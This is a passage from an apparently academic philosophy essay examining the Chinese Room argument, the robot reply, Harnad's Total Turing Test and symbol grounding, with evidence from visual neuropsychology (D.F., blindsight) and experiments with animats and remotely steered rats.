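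The pattern that the labels describe doesn't depend on us, even though we choose the labels. A computationalist can say that pain depends on the pattern, so swapping all the 0s and 1s in our description wouldn't change how much it hurts. This seems a good answer to Searle, as long as we can't also choose which physical states to group together. Putnam argued that with that freedom, we could count even a rock as running any finite automaton. Kanai and Ma therefore add that each group of physical states treated as one computational state must reflect a real distinction in the system, one that affects how the system behaves when something disturbs it.

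Their condition is also relevant to Olympia. In the improved parity machine, "odd" means that the wheel is in its second, third or fifth position, or that one of the backup machines is running and is in "odd". This list looks a lot like Putnam's list of minutes in the life of a rock. The three positions of the wheel have little in common except their label and what the backup machines would do if the next digit were unexpected. If that isn't enough for a real distinction, then Olympia doesn't have the computational states that Maudlin says it has, and his argument needs a machine that does.

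### Dancing with pixies

The computer scientist Mark Bishop turned Putnam's idea into an argument about consciousness that he calls "dancing with pixies". Suppose a robot feels pain for a minute because it runs a certain program on a known series of inputs. Since the inputs are fixed, the run is a single series of states, and we can find the same series in a rock. If running the program were enough for pain, there would be pain in the rock too, and in everything else around us. Bishop thinks it absurd to believe in these countless tiny conscious beings, the pixies, and concludes that no program is enough for consciousness.

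The obvious reply is that the rock, unlike the robot, wouldn't have responded correctly to other inputs. Bishop answers with a series of robots, each missing one more of the parts for handling inputs that never arrive. On the actual inputs, they all go through the same states and behave in the same way. If the missing parts matter to whether a robot feels pain, the pain has to fade or stop somewhere in the series while the robots go on complaining as before. Chalmers uses this kind of argument himself, and Bishop uses it here against Chalmers's reply to Putnam.

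Chalmers can point out that Joe had the same functional organisation as the person with the headache, whereas the robots in Bishop's series each have a different one. Chalmers's principle therefore doesn't imply that the robots feel the same. This reply is consistent, but it means accepting that an unused part can determine whether a system feels pain, which Maudlin finds incredible.

Bishop's argument has a gap at the other end of the series. Even the last robot has separate parts that act on one another in the way the program requires on that run. The rock's state in one minute helps cause its state in the next, but nobody has found parts in it that act on one another in that way. A computationalist could therefore follow Klein and say that the last robot still carries out the computation, and is still in pain, without saying the same about the rock.

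Klein (2019), in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, points out that Maudlin never needs the claim that rocks run every program. Maudlin assumes that the requirement about other inputs is enough to exclude rocks, then uses it against the computationalist. Together, the two arguments leave computationalists with a dilemma, because they must count rocks as running the program if they drop the requirement, and Olympia as running it if they keep the requirement in its simple form. Campero and colleagues list the two problems together as one of fourteen challenges to consciousness in digital machines. Percy (2024) thinks that computational theories have to compromise on at least one of three claims: that consciousness has effects, that the material is irrelevant, and that they can avoid finding consciousness almost everywhere.

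The most promising response is to require actual causal steps of the right kind, as Barnes and Klein do in different ways. That excludes the rock and probably Olympia, but not the operator with the toothache program, because he reads each symbol and follows the rule for it. A computationalist who adopts this requirement must still say who has the toothache, since the operator doesn't feel one.

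## A person who controls a robot without knowing it

The toothache program had no body. Like Schank's program, it took in one string of symbols and gave out another. A defender of strong AI might think the problem was this isolation from the world. People learn what a hamburger is by seeing, cooking and eating hamburgers, so perhaps a computer that could do the same would understand the word too.

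Searle heard this suggestion at Yale and called it the robot reply. Its supporters asked him to imagine a computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The computer would make the robot walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink, or do something very like these things. They said such a robot, unlike Schank's computer, would have genuine understanding and other mental states.

Searle answers by taking the computer's place again, this time inside the robot. He gets more Chinese symbols and more English rules for matching them. Some of the symbols come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors in the robot's limbs, but nobody has told him this. Searle says he is the robot's homunculus, the imaginary little man in the head who watches what the eyes deliver, but unlike the usual homunculus, he doesn't know what's going on.

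Suppose someone throws the robot a ball. Its camera turns the light into symbols, the operator looks up the rules for them, and the symbols he returns make the robot's hand close on the ball. (He would have to work unrealistically fast, but that matters more for what the program can explain.) The operator doesn't, in Searle's words, "see what comes into the robot's eyes" or "intend to move the robot's arm", and he may not even know that there is a robot.

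### Does the robot reply abandon strong AI?

Before he introduces the operator, Searle objects that the robot reply "tacitly concedes" that cognition is more than manipulating formal symbols, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. If a robot understands but a computer on a desk running the same program does not, then the program isn't enough for understanding. Anyone who defends strong AI by adding a robot's body has therefore given up the claim, as Searle first stated it, that running the right program is enough.

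Later in the same paper, however, Searle describes strong AI as the view that it is enough to run a program "with the right input and output". People who give the robot reply concede his point if the right input for catching a ball is a string of symbols, but not if it is light from the ball, because then strong AI required something like a camera all along. Searle clearly means strings, since he thinks the man in the original room already has the right input and output. But his opponents can defend the wider claim, which is still ambitious because it implies that nothing matters about the material between the camera and the motors except which program it runs.

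The explanation claim hardly suffers at all, since it never required the program to be enough by itself.

Searle needs more than his complaint, because he also argues that adding a camera and motors to Schank's program adds no understanding. That argument depends on the operator, who can carry out the program but can't do the camera's job. Harnad's periscope doesn't work here because the operator isn't the whole system.

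### What the operator lacks

When the robot catches the ball, the operator might lack the sensory-motor competence needed to catch it. He might also lack a state about the ball, such as a belief that it is coming from the left or an intention to catch it, or an experience, such as the look of the red ball or the feeling of reaching for it. Searle's remark about the robot's eyes and arm could refer to any of these three, and the four steps give a different result for each.

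Nobody thinks that a program alone is enough for catching a ball, since a computer without a body can't catch anything. The claim has to be that the program is enough once it controls a suitable body. A person could do the program's share of the work by hand without getting any better at catching. But the transfer step, from the person's lack of this ability to the robot's, is plainly false, because anyone can watch the robot catch the ball.

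Searle doesn't deny that the robot walks. He says that it is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program". That may be a good account of how the robot walks, but it is no reason to doubt that the robot walks, even if something else is missing.

The robot is also a better counterexample than Copeland's pyjama company to the inference from part to whole. In Searle's own story, the robot catches balls easily, even though one part of it can't catch them and doesn't know that anything is catching one. Searle can't reply that the person could internalise the whole system, because no one can internalise a physical robot.

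A critic could object that catching must be done on purpose, so the robot only appears to catch. Searle similarly thinks we speak metaphorically when we say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. This is a reasonable way to use the word "catching", but then the robot fails to catch because it lacks a purpose, and the dispute is about intentionality again.

The operator clearly has no states about the ball, just as he clearly doesn't understand Chinese. If someone asks him in English where the ball is, he will say "What ball?" Whether the robot lacks such states too depends on what makes a state be about something. Causal theories of meaning, like the one about kiwis, were gaining support around 1980, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding it a virtual world, couldn't wonder whether it was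 a brain in a vat, because its words "brain" and "vat" had no connection with brains or vats.

On a view like Putnam's, if balls regularly cause a certain symbol in the robot, and that symbol regularly causes the robot to catch them, then the symbol is plausibly about balls, whether or not the operator knows it. Similarly, a telegraph clerk could pass on a coded message about a shipwreck without being able to read it.

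Searle would answer that the telegram is about a shipwreck only because the sender and the reader understand it, whereas nobody at either end of the robot understands anything. This is a good answer, but supporters of the robot reply think that the right causal connections can give the robot's symbols meaning, as the sender and the reader do for the telegram, and Searle thinks they can't. The operator's ignorance doesn't help to settle this disagreement, since both sides expected him to be ignorant.

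The argument about seeing works much like the one about toothache, as long as it is about a particular experience, such as seeing a red ball against a blue sky. The operator can work from memory with his eyes shut and truthfully report that he saw no ball, but a second subject might have seen it without his noticing.

The transfer step is a little weaker here than it was for pain, because the camera stays outside the operator even after he has memorised the program. The robot also seems a less far-fetched candidate for the second subject than a pattern in the operator's head, because it has its own body and looks at the world from its own position.

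### A robot with a simulated brain

Searle comes closest to granting a robot a mind when he discusses what he calls the combination reply, which he heard at Berkeley and Stanford. The reply describes a robot with a brain-shaped computer in its skull, programmed with all the synapses of a human brain. The robot behaves exactly like a person, and we think of the whole thing as a single system. According to the reply, we would surely have to say that this system had intentionality.

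Searle agrees that it would be rational, even irresistible, to think the robot had a mind, as long as we knew nothing more about it. He adds that the simulated synapses would be irrelevant, since we would be judging by how the robot looked and behaved. If we then learned that a man inside was matching meaningless symbols by rule, he says, we would regard the robot as "an ingenious mechanical dummy", because we could explain its behaviour without supposing that it had a mind. He thinks apes and dogs are different because we can't make sense of their behaviour without attributing mental states to them, and we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us.

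The encyclopedia assumes that Searle would say the same if the android turned out to be one's spouse. It also mentions a television episode, which Steven Pinker discusses, in which the hero falls in love with his companion even though he knows from the start that she is an android. Searle may therefore be wrong about how people would react, though people's reactions wouldn't show whether the android had a mind.

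Searle's argument has a more serious problem. Finding another explanation for the robot's behaviour would remove one reason to think that it has a mind, but it wouldn't give us a reason to think that it has none. Similarly, neuroscientists may one day explain every movement a dog makes in terms of its neurons, without mentioning that it wants food. Searle would still say that the dog has desires, because its neurons cause them and so the two explanations don't compete.

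A functionalist will say the same about the robot's program. To block this reply, Searle has to assume that neurons can cause mental states and that running a program can't, but the robot example was meant to support that conclusion.

### Is the man the wrong kind of link?

The encyclopedia reports that Fodor, in his 1980 reply, accepted much of what Searle said, including that running the same program as someone's brain isn't enough for having that person's beliefs. A computer also needs the right causal connections with the world, and Fodor thought a connection through a man in the robot's head was not one of them. Nobody yet knows which connections are right, but Searle can't infer from the failure of this one that no connection would work.

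Fodor is right about the inference, but it is less clear why the operator should be a bad link. It is natural to say that you see a football match when you watch it on television but not when a friend describes it over the phone, because the friend's words depend on what he notices and what he believes about football. The operator contributes nothing of this kind. He returns exactly the symbols an electronic processor would have returned, and the ball affects the robot's hand as reliably through him as through a circuit.

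By 1991 Fodor had moved from this reply to the objection, which Searle called desperate, that the man isn't running the program at all. This shifted the emphasis from the robot's connections with the world to what happens inside it. Fodor concluded that Searle's set-up has no bearing on whether a system equivalent, in a suitably strong sense, to a Chinese speaker's brain could speak Chinese.

The robot makes Fodor's later view harder to accept. If the operator prevents the program from running, something else must have guided the robot's hand to the ball. Fodor could say that the robot was running something with the same effects as the program, but he would have to explain why the difference matters for understanding but not for catching.

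Fodor also argued in 1980 that there was considerable evidence that mental processes involve manipulating symbols, and that Searle had offered no alternative account of those processes. People sometimes call this his "only game in town" argument. It supports the explanation claim, but it doesn't show that a program is enough for any mental state.

### Brains, people and bean sprouts

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, objected in 1988 that Searle had confused a person with a part of a person. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Boden's Reply* explains her point with a red apple. The person sees the apple, while the eye only passes on information about the light. Likewise, computational psychologists say that the person, not the brain, sees bean sprouts or understands English, although the brain makes this possible. Searle plays the role of the brain inside the robot,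 so Boden would expect him not to see the ball. She calls it a category mistake to look for the robot's understanding in him.

Searle rejects the distinction. When Dennett drew it in 1980, Searle replied that he saw nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English or is conscious. He thought denying this was as implausible as insisting that he digests pizza and his stomach doesn't.

Even if brains do see things, the operator need not see the ball just because he is doing a brain's work. He does that work by using his own brain to follow rules that describe the work of another, and what he can see still depends on his own brain. Boden's objection therefore holds even if Searle is right about brains, although it then looks much like the virtual mind reply.

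Boden also denied that the room contains nothing but syntax, because the operator must understand enough English to follow the rules. This argument seems weak, since the operator knew English before he entered the room, and an electronic computer doesn't read its program in English. Her better argument was that programs aren't pure syntax because they make machines do things. She thought this gave a program "a toehold in semantics", through what it causes and not through what it refers to. If a certain instruction always closes the robot's hand, it means "close the hand" in some sense, whether or not anyone reads it that way. But this is much less than having a thought about a ball, and a thought about a hamburger would require even more.

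Georges Rey defended a combination of the systems reply and the robot reply in 1986. He pointed out that the system in Searle's original room isn't functionally equivalent to a Chinese speaker, who can see and act as well as converse. In 2002 he added that Searle treats functionalism as a theory about only inputs and outputs, when functionalists also care about what happens in between. He sketched a "modest mind" that perceives its surroundings, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals, and translates between Chinese and an inner system of representation. Rey thinks we would need to attribute the same states to such a system as to an ordinary Chinese speaker to explain what it does.

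Searle's mechanical dummy already answers this, since the rulebook is supposed to explain everything the robot does. With enough patience, someone could use the rulebook to predict the robot's every movement. But he might finish the calculation without noticing that the robot went left because the ball did, and would have gone right if the ball had. Rey seems right that describing this pattern would require talking about detecting and aiming. That is a reason to say that the robot has states about the ball, at least in a functionalist's sense, but it gives much less support to the idea that the robot visually experiences the ball.

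### Could the operator learn what the symbols mean?

Tim Crane suggested in 1991 that if Searle memorised the rules and then acted among Chinese people, he would soon realise what the symbols meant. This is probably true, but it changes the thought experiment. Searle had already answered a similar suggestion from Dennett, who asked him to suppose that the robot was Searle's own body. Searle imagined a rule requiring him to pass the salt whenever somebody held up a certain sign. He would quickly guess what the sign meant, but by attaching a meaning to it he would be beginning to learn Chinese. One could just as easily describe a case in which he had no way to work out what the symbols meant, even with his own body.

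The operator in Crane's story learns by using his own eyes and intelligence, neither of which the program supplied. His success therefore doesn't show that the program is enough for understanding, just as learning Chinese in a lesson wouldn't show it. Crane more or less agrees. He thinks meaning might begin to arise once the outside world has some effect on the room, and he says this concedes that thinking can't be just symbol manipulation.

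Researchers in developmental robotics explore the same idea using robots with no person inside. They might show a robot an object from several angles while telling it the object's name. This tests the robot reply more fairly than Crane's story does, because there is no human operator to do the learning. If the robot then uses the name correctly, it has acquired a competence, but this leaves open the old question of whether it has acquired anything more.

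In his encyclopedia entry, Cole imagines asking the robot in Chinese what it sees. It might answer "My old friend Shakey". If we phone Searle inside it and ask him the same question in English, he might answer "These same four walls". Cole then supposes that the robot is a giant that smashes much of Tokyo while Searle keeps following his rules. Searle isn't guilty, because he didn't do it.

In this example, what the robot does clearly isn't what the operator does. It doesn't follow that the robot is the agent instead, because destruction can happen without an agent, as when a typhoon smashes much of Tokyo. The robot does differ from a typhoon if it steps around the tanks and heads for the power station, which is again evidence of competence and perhaps of goals. But this behavior doesn't show whether the robot sees the tanks the way a person would.

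### Skilled action without reported sight

People are inclined to think the robot sees partly because someone who catches a ball has usually seen it. But evidence from patients with brain damage suggests that the ability to act on something can be separate from the ability to say what one sees.

Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, describe D.F., a woman who nearly died of carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988, when she was 34. She can still see colours and textures, but she can't recognise objects by their shape, or even tell a square block from a rectangular one with the same surface area.

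D.F.'s best-known test used an upright disc with a large slot, which the experimenters set at different angles. Milner (2017), in *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?*, reports that her attempts to describe or otherwise indicate the slot's angle showed little or no relationship to the real angle. But she had no difficulty posting a card through the slot from arm's length. Video showed her hand starting to turn the right way as soon as it moved. When she had to keep her arm still and tilt a similar card to match the slot's angle, she couldn't.

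The same thing happened with the width of blocks. A healthy person who reaches for a block opens the finger and thumb in advance. The gap is widest about 75 per cent of the way there, and it is larger for wider blocks. D.F. did this too. But when the experimenters asked her to show a block's width with her finger and thumb without reaching for it, her answers were unrelated to the width. She could show a length of five centimetres with her eyes closed as accurately as anyone else, so the problem wasn't in her fingers.

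Goodale and Milner explained these results in 1992 by proposing that the brain processes visual information in two streams. The ventral stream runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe and produces what we consciously perceive and recognise. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal lobe at the back of the head and guides movement. D.F. had lost an important shape-processing area of the ventral stream on both sides. R.V., a patient with parietal damage, showed the opposite pattern. She could easily tell irregular flat shapes apart, but she put her fingers in the wrong places when she picked them up, and the shapes often slipped from her grasp.

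D.F.'s skill has limits. When experimenters showed her a block, took it away and asked her two seconds later to grasp it as if it were still there, her grip did not match its width. Healthy people can still match it after thirty seconds. When she tried to post a T-shaped object through a T-shaped opening, she succeeded on about half of the trials. On the others, the object was nearly always turned about 90 degrees from the correct orientation.

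Other researchers have questioned how good her skill is and what it depends on. Himmelbach and colleagues compared her earlier results with those of a new group of 20 healthy people her age. She was slightly but significantly worse than they were at posting cards, and she chose poorer places to hold pebble-like shapes. Even so, her actions were much better than her reports, and the gap was far larger than in the healthy group.

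Schenk used a mirror to show D.F. a block that wasn't where it seemed to be, so her hand closed on nothing. Her grip then no longer matched the block's width at all. He concluded that her vision can't guide her hand by itself and that she normally makes up for this by feeling the objects she grasps. Whitwell and colleagues think that someone who reaches for a block that isn't there is only pretending to grasp it, and that pretending relies on the conscious perception D.F. lacks. As evidence, they note that healthy people's grips in the mirror task look more like estimates of width than like ordinary grasps. This is a fair answer, though two of the three researchers proposed the two-streams hypothesis. It also implies that D.F.'s skill is narrower than it first seemed.

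D.F.'s damage is also not purely ventral. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* mentions a small area of damage in her left parietal lobe and thinning of the cortex in both parietal lobes. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, recall that she reaches and grasps poorly when a target is off to one side. They suggest that her parietal damage could cause this, but it might also mean that some actions need the ventral stream. If so, the division between seeing and acting is less neat than the original hypothesis implied.

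D.F. is not blind, which matters more for the robot. She knows there is a slot in front of her and can see the colour of the disc. Her case suggests that a person can use the angle of a slot without being able to report it, but it does not suggest that she could post the card without any visual experience.

Blindsight looks closer to that. It occurs in people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. After an operation, the best-known patient, D.B., said he saw nothing in most of the left half of his visual field. But when the psychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues asked him in the 1970s to guess, he could point quite accurately to lights there and usually tell a vertical line from a horizontal one.

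D.B. may have seen something. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that people with blindsight may have degraded conscious vision, and say they see nothing because they are cautious about what counts as seeing. Blindsight is also a poor model for a robot that walks and hammers nails, since these patients mostly have to be prompted to guess and make little use of the blind area in daily life.

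If the investigators' descriptions of D.F. and D.B. are even roughly accurate, a robot's success at posting cards is weak evidence that it sees the slot. Its success isn't evidence that it doesn't see the slot either, since most people who post cards do see it. Supporters of the robot reply who are interested in experience therefore need another reason to think that a robot with the right skills would have it.

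The patients are also a problem for Searle, who takes the operator's "What ball?" to show that nothing in the operator is about a ball. D.F. can sincerely say that she can't tell which way the slot is tilted while something in her brain turns her wrist to match it. Searle could reply that whatever turns her wrist is just physiology and isn't about anything, as he says of the robot's wiring. But when D.F. gets the T-shaped opening wrong, she is off by about 90 degrees, as we would expect if her brain had picked up the angle of the wrong stroke of the T. It is natural to call this a mistake about the opening, although Searle might point out that we also say a thermostat is wrong about the temperature.

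## Sensors and muscles as parts that are not computation

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a set value, and turns on a furnace if the room is too cold. A person with a rulebook could take over the comparison. Someone would hand him "17", and he would look up the rule for numbers below 20 and hand back "1", without knowing the numbers had anything to do with heating. But he couldn't replace the thermometer or the furnace this way, because exchanging symbols by rule doesn't detect warmth or produce it.

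Cameras and motors are transducers, devices that turn one physical quantity into another. A camera turns light into electrical signals, and a motor turns electrical signals into force. A computer can simulate either one. A simulated camera takes numbers that describe light and calculates the signals a real camera would give, but switching on a lamp next to the computer changes nothing in the simulation. Harnad makes the same point about simulated furnaces, which can't heat anything, and simulated aeroplanes, which can't fly. He accepts the Chinese Room argument against programs that only exchange text, but he thinks it can't work against a robot that sees.

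### A dilemma for the operator

Suppose a robot acts exactly as if it sees. To show that it doesn't really see, Searle would have to do everything that happens inside the robot and still fail to see. Since the robot must have sensors, Harnad thinks Searle has only two options:

1. He takes the sensors' output and works on that, as he did inside his own robot. But then he isn't doing everything the robot does, so it's no wonder that he doesn't see. Harnad calls the systems reply hand-waving in the case of Chinese, but here he says it "would be perfectly correct".
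2. He looks at the ball himself, so that his own eyes do the sensors' work. But then he sees the ball.

The same goes for movement. Either the robot's motors do the catching, or the operator catches the ball with his own hand.

For Harnad's robot, the sufficiency step must instead say that a program *and suitable sensors* are enough for seeing. If the operator only follows the program, the hand execution step fails, because he has left out the sensors. If he uses his eyes as the sensors, the absence step fails, because he then sees.

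Adding sensors and muscles doesn't help strong AI. Harnad said in 2001 that if the mind is a hybrid of computation and something else, it is still false that mental states are just computational states. The robot is exempt from Searle's argument only because some of what it needs isn't computation, so the program alone isn't enough for seeing. The program also doesn't fully explain how the robot sees, since a full explanation must include how the camera responds to light.

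### The Total Turing Test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that we should accept a computer as intelligent if it could correspond in writing so well that nobody could tell it from a person. Harnad thinks this test is too narrow, because people also recognise, handle and describe the things around them. His Total Turing Test requires a robot that can do everything people can do in the real world of objects and people, and whose behaviour people can't distinguish from a real person's over a lifetime.

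Harnad explains the levels of testing with an artificial duck. The easiest test requires only that it quack like a duck. A harder one requires that it also walk, swim and do everything else a duck does, and the hardest requires that it also be just like a duck on the inside. For humans, he calls the corresponding tests T2 (Turing's written test), T3 (the Total Turing Test) and T4. *Minds, Machines and Turing* places "toy" programs, which reproduce only fragments of what we do, below all three. Harnad guesses that T4 is unnecessary, because anyone who could build a robot that passed T3 would already have solved the main problems.

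Hauser (1993), in *Reaping the Whirlwind*, objects that nobody uses a test as demanding as the Total Turing Test in everyday life. We say that a dog wants to go out, though no dog could pass even Turing's version. The Total Turing Test also seems to exclude people who are blind, deaf or paralysed. Harnad had already answered that it is better to model the normal case first, but Hauser doubts that there is one. Humans are impaired in smell compared with dogs and in echolocation compared with bats, and no single person can do most of what people can do.

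This is a good objection if a robot must pass the test to count as having a mind. But Harnad said in 2001 that a robot could fail the test and still have one, which makes the test more like a target for engineers. Sensory-motor competence requires a much smaller test, since a robot that reliably catches balls is competent at catching them even if it can't do anything else.

### Symbol grounding

Harnad also wants a robot because of what he calls the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols inside a system could be connected with things in the world and not only with other symbols. He compares it to learning the meanings of words from a dictionary alone. Every definition consists of more words, so a person who knew none of the words to begin with would keep looking them up without learning what any of them meant.

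A person who had learned a few words from experience could learn the rest from a dictionary. Harnad suggests that a robot could do the same. Its most basic symbols would name categories that its sensors can pick out. In an example from 1990, a system that can recognise horses and stripes learns that a zebra is a horse with stripes. It could then recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

In 1991 Harnad found it hard to imagine a machine that could chat coherently about objects "till doomsday" if it knew them only by hearsay. He noted that many species can perceive and act without language, but he knew of none that has language without those abilities. Chatbots trained only on text have since made such a machine much easier to imagine. Harnad could say that their words still aren't grounded, or that the chatbots are borrowing from the people who wrote the text and had encountered the objects.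 Either reply would imply that grounding is necessary for meaning but not for fluent conversation.

Hauser argued in 1993 that if linguistic ability depends on sensory-motor ability, the written test already checks for both, so adding a robot is unnecessary. If it doesn't, a machine's failure at robotic tasks is not evidence about its linguistic ability. The way out of this dilemma is to say that sensors are needed for *real* understanding, whatever a machine can do without them. But Hauser points out that this distinction rests on the Chinese Room argument, so anyone who doubts that argument, as he does, has little reason to add robotic tasks to the test.

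### Do the sensors belong to the mind?

Searle could accept Harnad's first option without harm to his own argument. A digital camera turns light into numbers almost immediately, and from then on the robot's processor only computes, which the operator can do by hand. If seeing begins after the camera has produced the numbers, the operator leaves out nothing that matters, and his failure to see is as good evidence as his failure to feel a toothache. Harnad therefore has to explain why the camera is part of what sees and not just a source of its input.

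A part that isn't computation, such as a camera, blocks the Chinese Room argument only if it contributes to the capacity itself, beyond keeping the program running. It isn't enough that the operator can't do the part's job. He can't do a battery's job either, but nobody thinks a battery protects a laptop from the argument, since any other power source would leave the laptop's computation unchanged.

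Sensors clearly contribute to catching a ball, but it is less clear that they contribute to experience. People see in dreams with their eyes shut, and surgeons can make a patient see flashes of light by stimulating the visual part of the brain directly. Like Harnad's toothache in a missing tooth, these cases suggest that an experience can occur without its usual cause.

Harnad has a better answer. He argues that sensory processes are involved throughout the system, unlike the light sensor that opens a bank's doors, which is a simple add-on. The brain has several internal maps that roughly preserve the layout of the retina, so it is hard to say where the input ends and the thinking begins. If seeing depends on the physical maps themselves, then an operator who receives a list of numbers lacks those maps as well as a camera.

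This might be true, but it is a hypothesis about how brains and successful robots work, and the dilemma doesn't support it. A computer can store a map as a grid of numbers and use it to steer a robot. Searle's opponents would dispute that a physical map does anything for the mind that the grid can't.

### A simulated robot in a simulated world

Suppose a programmer simulates the entire scene, including the robot, the ball and the light. The simulated camera turns numbers that describe light into other numbers, which go to a simulated processor. There are no real sensors, so the operator can carry out the whole simulation by hand. He is the entire system again, and he will truthfully report that he saw no ball.

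Harnad has to say that the simulated robot doesn't see, because its camera doesn't respond to any light. The simulated robot plainly doesn't detect a ball, since there is no ball to detect. But its simulated processor may go through the same steps as a real robot's. If it does, and only the real robot has a visual experience, the difference must come from something that happens before the processor gets its input.

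We could also leave the real processor where it is and switch its input from the camera to the simulation. It would receive the same numbers, so it would carry on as before. Would an experience stop at the switch? If someone did this to a person, using perfect copies of the signals in her optic nerves, most of us would expect her to notice nothing.

Harnad would say that the cases are different, because her brain still has internal parts that aren't computation, even after she has lost her eyes. That may be right, but then his argument depends on those internal parts, and a robot with a digital processor behind an ordinary camera doesn't have them. The camera therefore seems a weak reason to think that such a robot has experiences its simulated twin lacks.

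None of this shows that the twin has any experiences. The operator's report that he saw no ball leaves open whether a second subject saw one.

### Can the operator become the whole robot?

Hauser's main objection is to Harnad's second option. Harnad assumes that if the operator's eyes do the sensors' work, the operator will see. But his eyes only have to turn light into some other kind of signal, and they might do this without his being conscious of seeing anything, as apparently happens in blindsight. If blindsight counts as seeing, the operator in the original room might have a "blind" understanding of Chinese. If it doesn't, the operator can do everything the robot does without seeing, so the Chinese Room argument applies to the robot too. Hauser concludes that the argument works against both the original program and the robot, or against neither.

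Blindsight isn't an ideal example, because the operator can't apply rules to signals he isn't aware of. In a better example, surgeons cut the operator's optic nerves and connect his eyes to a device that reads out numbers through an earpiece. He applies the rules he has memorised and says other numbers aloud, which a second device uses to stimulate his arm muscles. If he could work impossibly fast, his hand would catch a ball thrown to him.

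His retinas turned the light into signals and his muscles did the catching, so apart from two small devices, he is now the whole robot. Yet he would still say "What ball?" Working eyes let a person see only if they are connected to the rest of the person in the right way, so Hauser seems right that the second option doesn't always end with the operator seeing.

Schweizer (2012), in *The Externalist Foundations of a Truly Total Turing Test*, reports that Searle told Dennett, and also Harnad in 1994, that he could in principle realise the entire robot and still not understand Chinese. Schweizer isn't sure this makes sense but grants it for the sake of argument. He then objects that "Searle" has come to mean two different things, a conscious subject and a complicated physical system with a body and a brain.

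Suppose someone tells the system in Chinese to raise its right hand and hop on its left foot. Searle, the conscious subject, doesn't understand the instruction, so he can't follow it. But the physical system can process the instruction and hop, since by hypothesis it passes the test. So we can't infer that the system lacks an ability because the subject lacks it.

The operator with the earpiece fits this description well, since his body catches the ball even though he doesn't know how. Hauser's objection can therefore restore the hand execution and absence steps, but it leaves the transfer step as weak as before.

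### What passing the test would leave open

Schweizer thinks Searle has no good reply to a robot that passes the Total Turing Test, but he also thinks the test is too easy. A newly built robot with English already installed could say "water" in all the right places without ever having come across any. Schweizer accepts causal theories of meaning, on which the robot's word doesn't yet refer to water, because people get the word's meaning partly from their dealings with water itself.

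People also connect their words to things through one another. Most people can talk about gold even though they couldn't tell it from chalcopyrite, a yellow mineral, because their community includes experts who can. Schweizer allows that a robot might gain both kinds of connection by living among us for a while, but it would still be relying on a language that humans had made. To pass his Truly Total Turing Test, robots of that *kind* would have to produce a comparable language and culture themselves.

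This demand seems unreasonable if we only want to know whether a robot can perceive and move. The history of its words may affect what they mean, but the new robot could catch a ball on its first day.

Harnad's own worry is that a robot could do everything we do and feel nothing. He had earlier thought this highly unlikely, but in 1991 he argued that no test could rule it out, since the robot might behave perfectly while there was "nobody home". Physicists believe in things they can't observe when a theory wouldn't work without them, but an explanation of how the robot passes the test would work just as well if the robot had no feelings. Even a robot whose words were fully grounded might therefore lack understanding in Harnad's sense, which requires feeling as well as ability.

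Hauser finds Harnad's position inconsistent. Harnad says that there is "no evidence" for him that anyone else has a mind, but he recommends the Total Turing Test as the best way to find out what physical conditions a mind requires. If passing a test is no evidence of a mind, passing a harder one can't be better evidence. Harnad would do better to say that behaviour is some evidence of a mind but never conclusive. Schweizer's *Could There be a Turing Test for Qualia?* takes roughly this view. We believe that other people are conscious, and he argues that an artefact should have to meet the full linguistic and robotic standard before we judge it to be conscious too.

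Harnad's dilemma thus counters one argument for the claim that the robot doesn't see, but it gives us little reason to think that the robot has visual experiences.

### Steered rats and robots with living neurons

*Zombie Mouse in a Chinese Room* (Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues, 2015) argues that Searle's argument still applies when the sensors and motors are living rather than metal. Its examples are real experiments that combine animals with machines. Bishop is the computer scientist who gave the argument about pixies.

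In one of the experiments, Kevin Warwick, Slawomir Nasuto and colleagues at the University of Reading used living neurons to control a small robot. They took cortical tissue from rat foetuses and grew thousands of neurons from it on an array of electrodes. The neurons had lost their connections but soon formed new ones, and the culture matured after about a month. Its electrical activity then drove the robot's wheels, while signals from the robot's sensors went back to the neurons as brief pulses. The robot could avoid simple obstacles. Researchers call this kind of robot an animat.

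In another experiment, in 2002, Sanjiv Talwar, John Chapin and colleagues used a whole rat as the body. They put electrodes into areas of rats' brains that process touch and into an area involved in reward. They used a pulse that felt like a touch on the left or right whiskers to signal which way to turn, and gave a rewarding pulse if the rat obeyed. After several days of training, a person could steer the rat by remote control. In 2007 Viviana Gradinaru and colleagues made animals move directly, without training, by using light to activate particular neurons. A mouse controlled in this way may keep turning left for as long as the light source is on.

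Nasuto and colleagues argue that the animat does not understand that it is facing a wall, and that the steered animals do not understand what they are doing. They give different reasons for the two cases.

The animat has real neurons but hardly any body. This point follows Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson, who argued that a brain in a vat would need something very like a living body to be conscious, one that regulates its own internal processes and interacts with the outside world. A culture of neurons connected to wheels interacts with the world in a very simple way, but it has no body of its own to regulate.

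The steered rat has a complete body with working eyes and muscles. Nasuto and colleagues think the trouble is where its movements come from. Normally an animal's needs lead it to move, as when a hungry rat heads for food. The experimenter causes the steered rat's movements, which then use up energy that the rat has to replace. They compare the rat to someone with alien hand syndrome, whose arm does things he didn't intend. He can see what his arm is doing, but only as any other observer could.

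The comparison fits the mouse that turns in circles better than the trained rat. The rat turns left because it has learned that turning left brings a reward, much as a dog sits when its owner says "sit". The cue and the reward are artificial, but the rat seems to be acting for a reason of its own.

Even the mouse case only shows that an animal can fail to understand *why* it is moving. Nobody would conclude that the mouse can't see the walls as it goes round, or that the man with the alien hand can't see his hand. So these cases don't show that real eyes are insufficient for sight.

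The cultured neurons and the rat are also quite far from the Chinese Room. Nobody does the neurons' work by hand and reports that he understood nothing. Someone does control the rat, but this experimenter knows exactly what the commands mean, though the rat may not, whereas Searle inside the robot didn't know what the body was doing.

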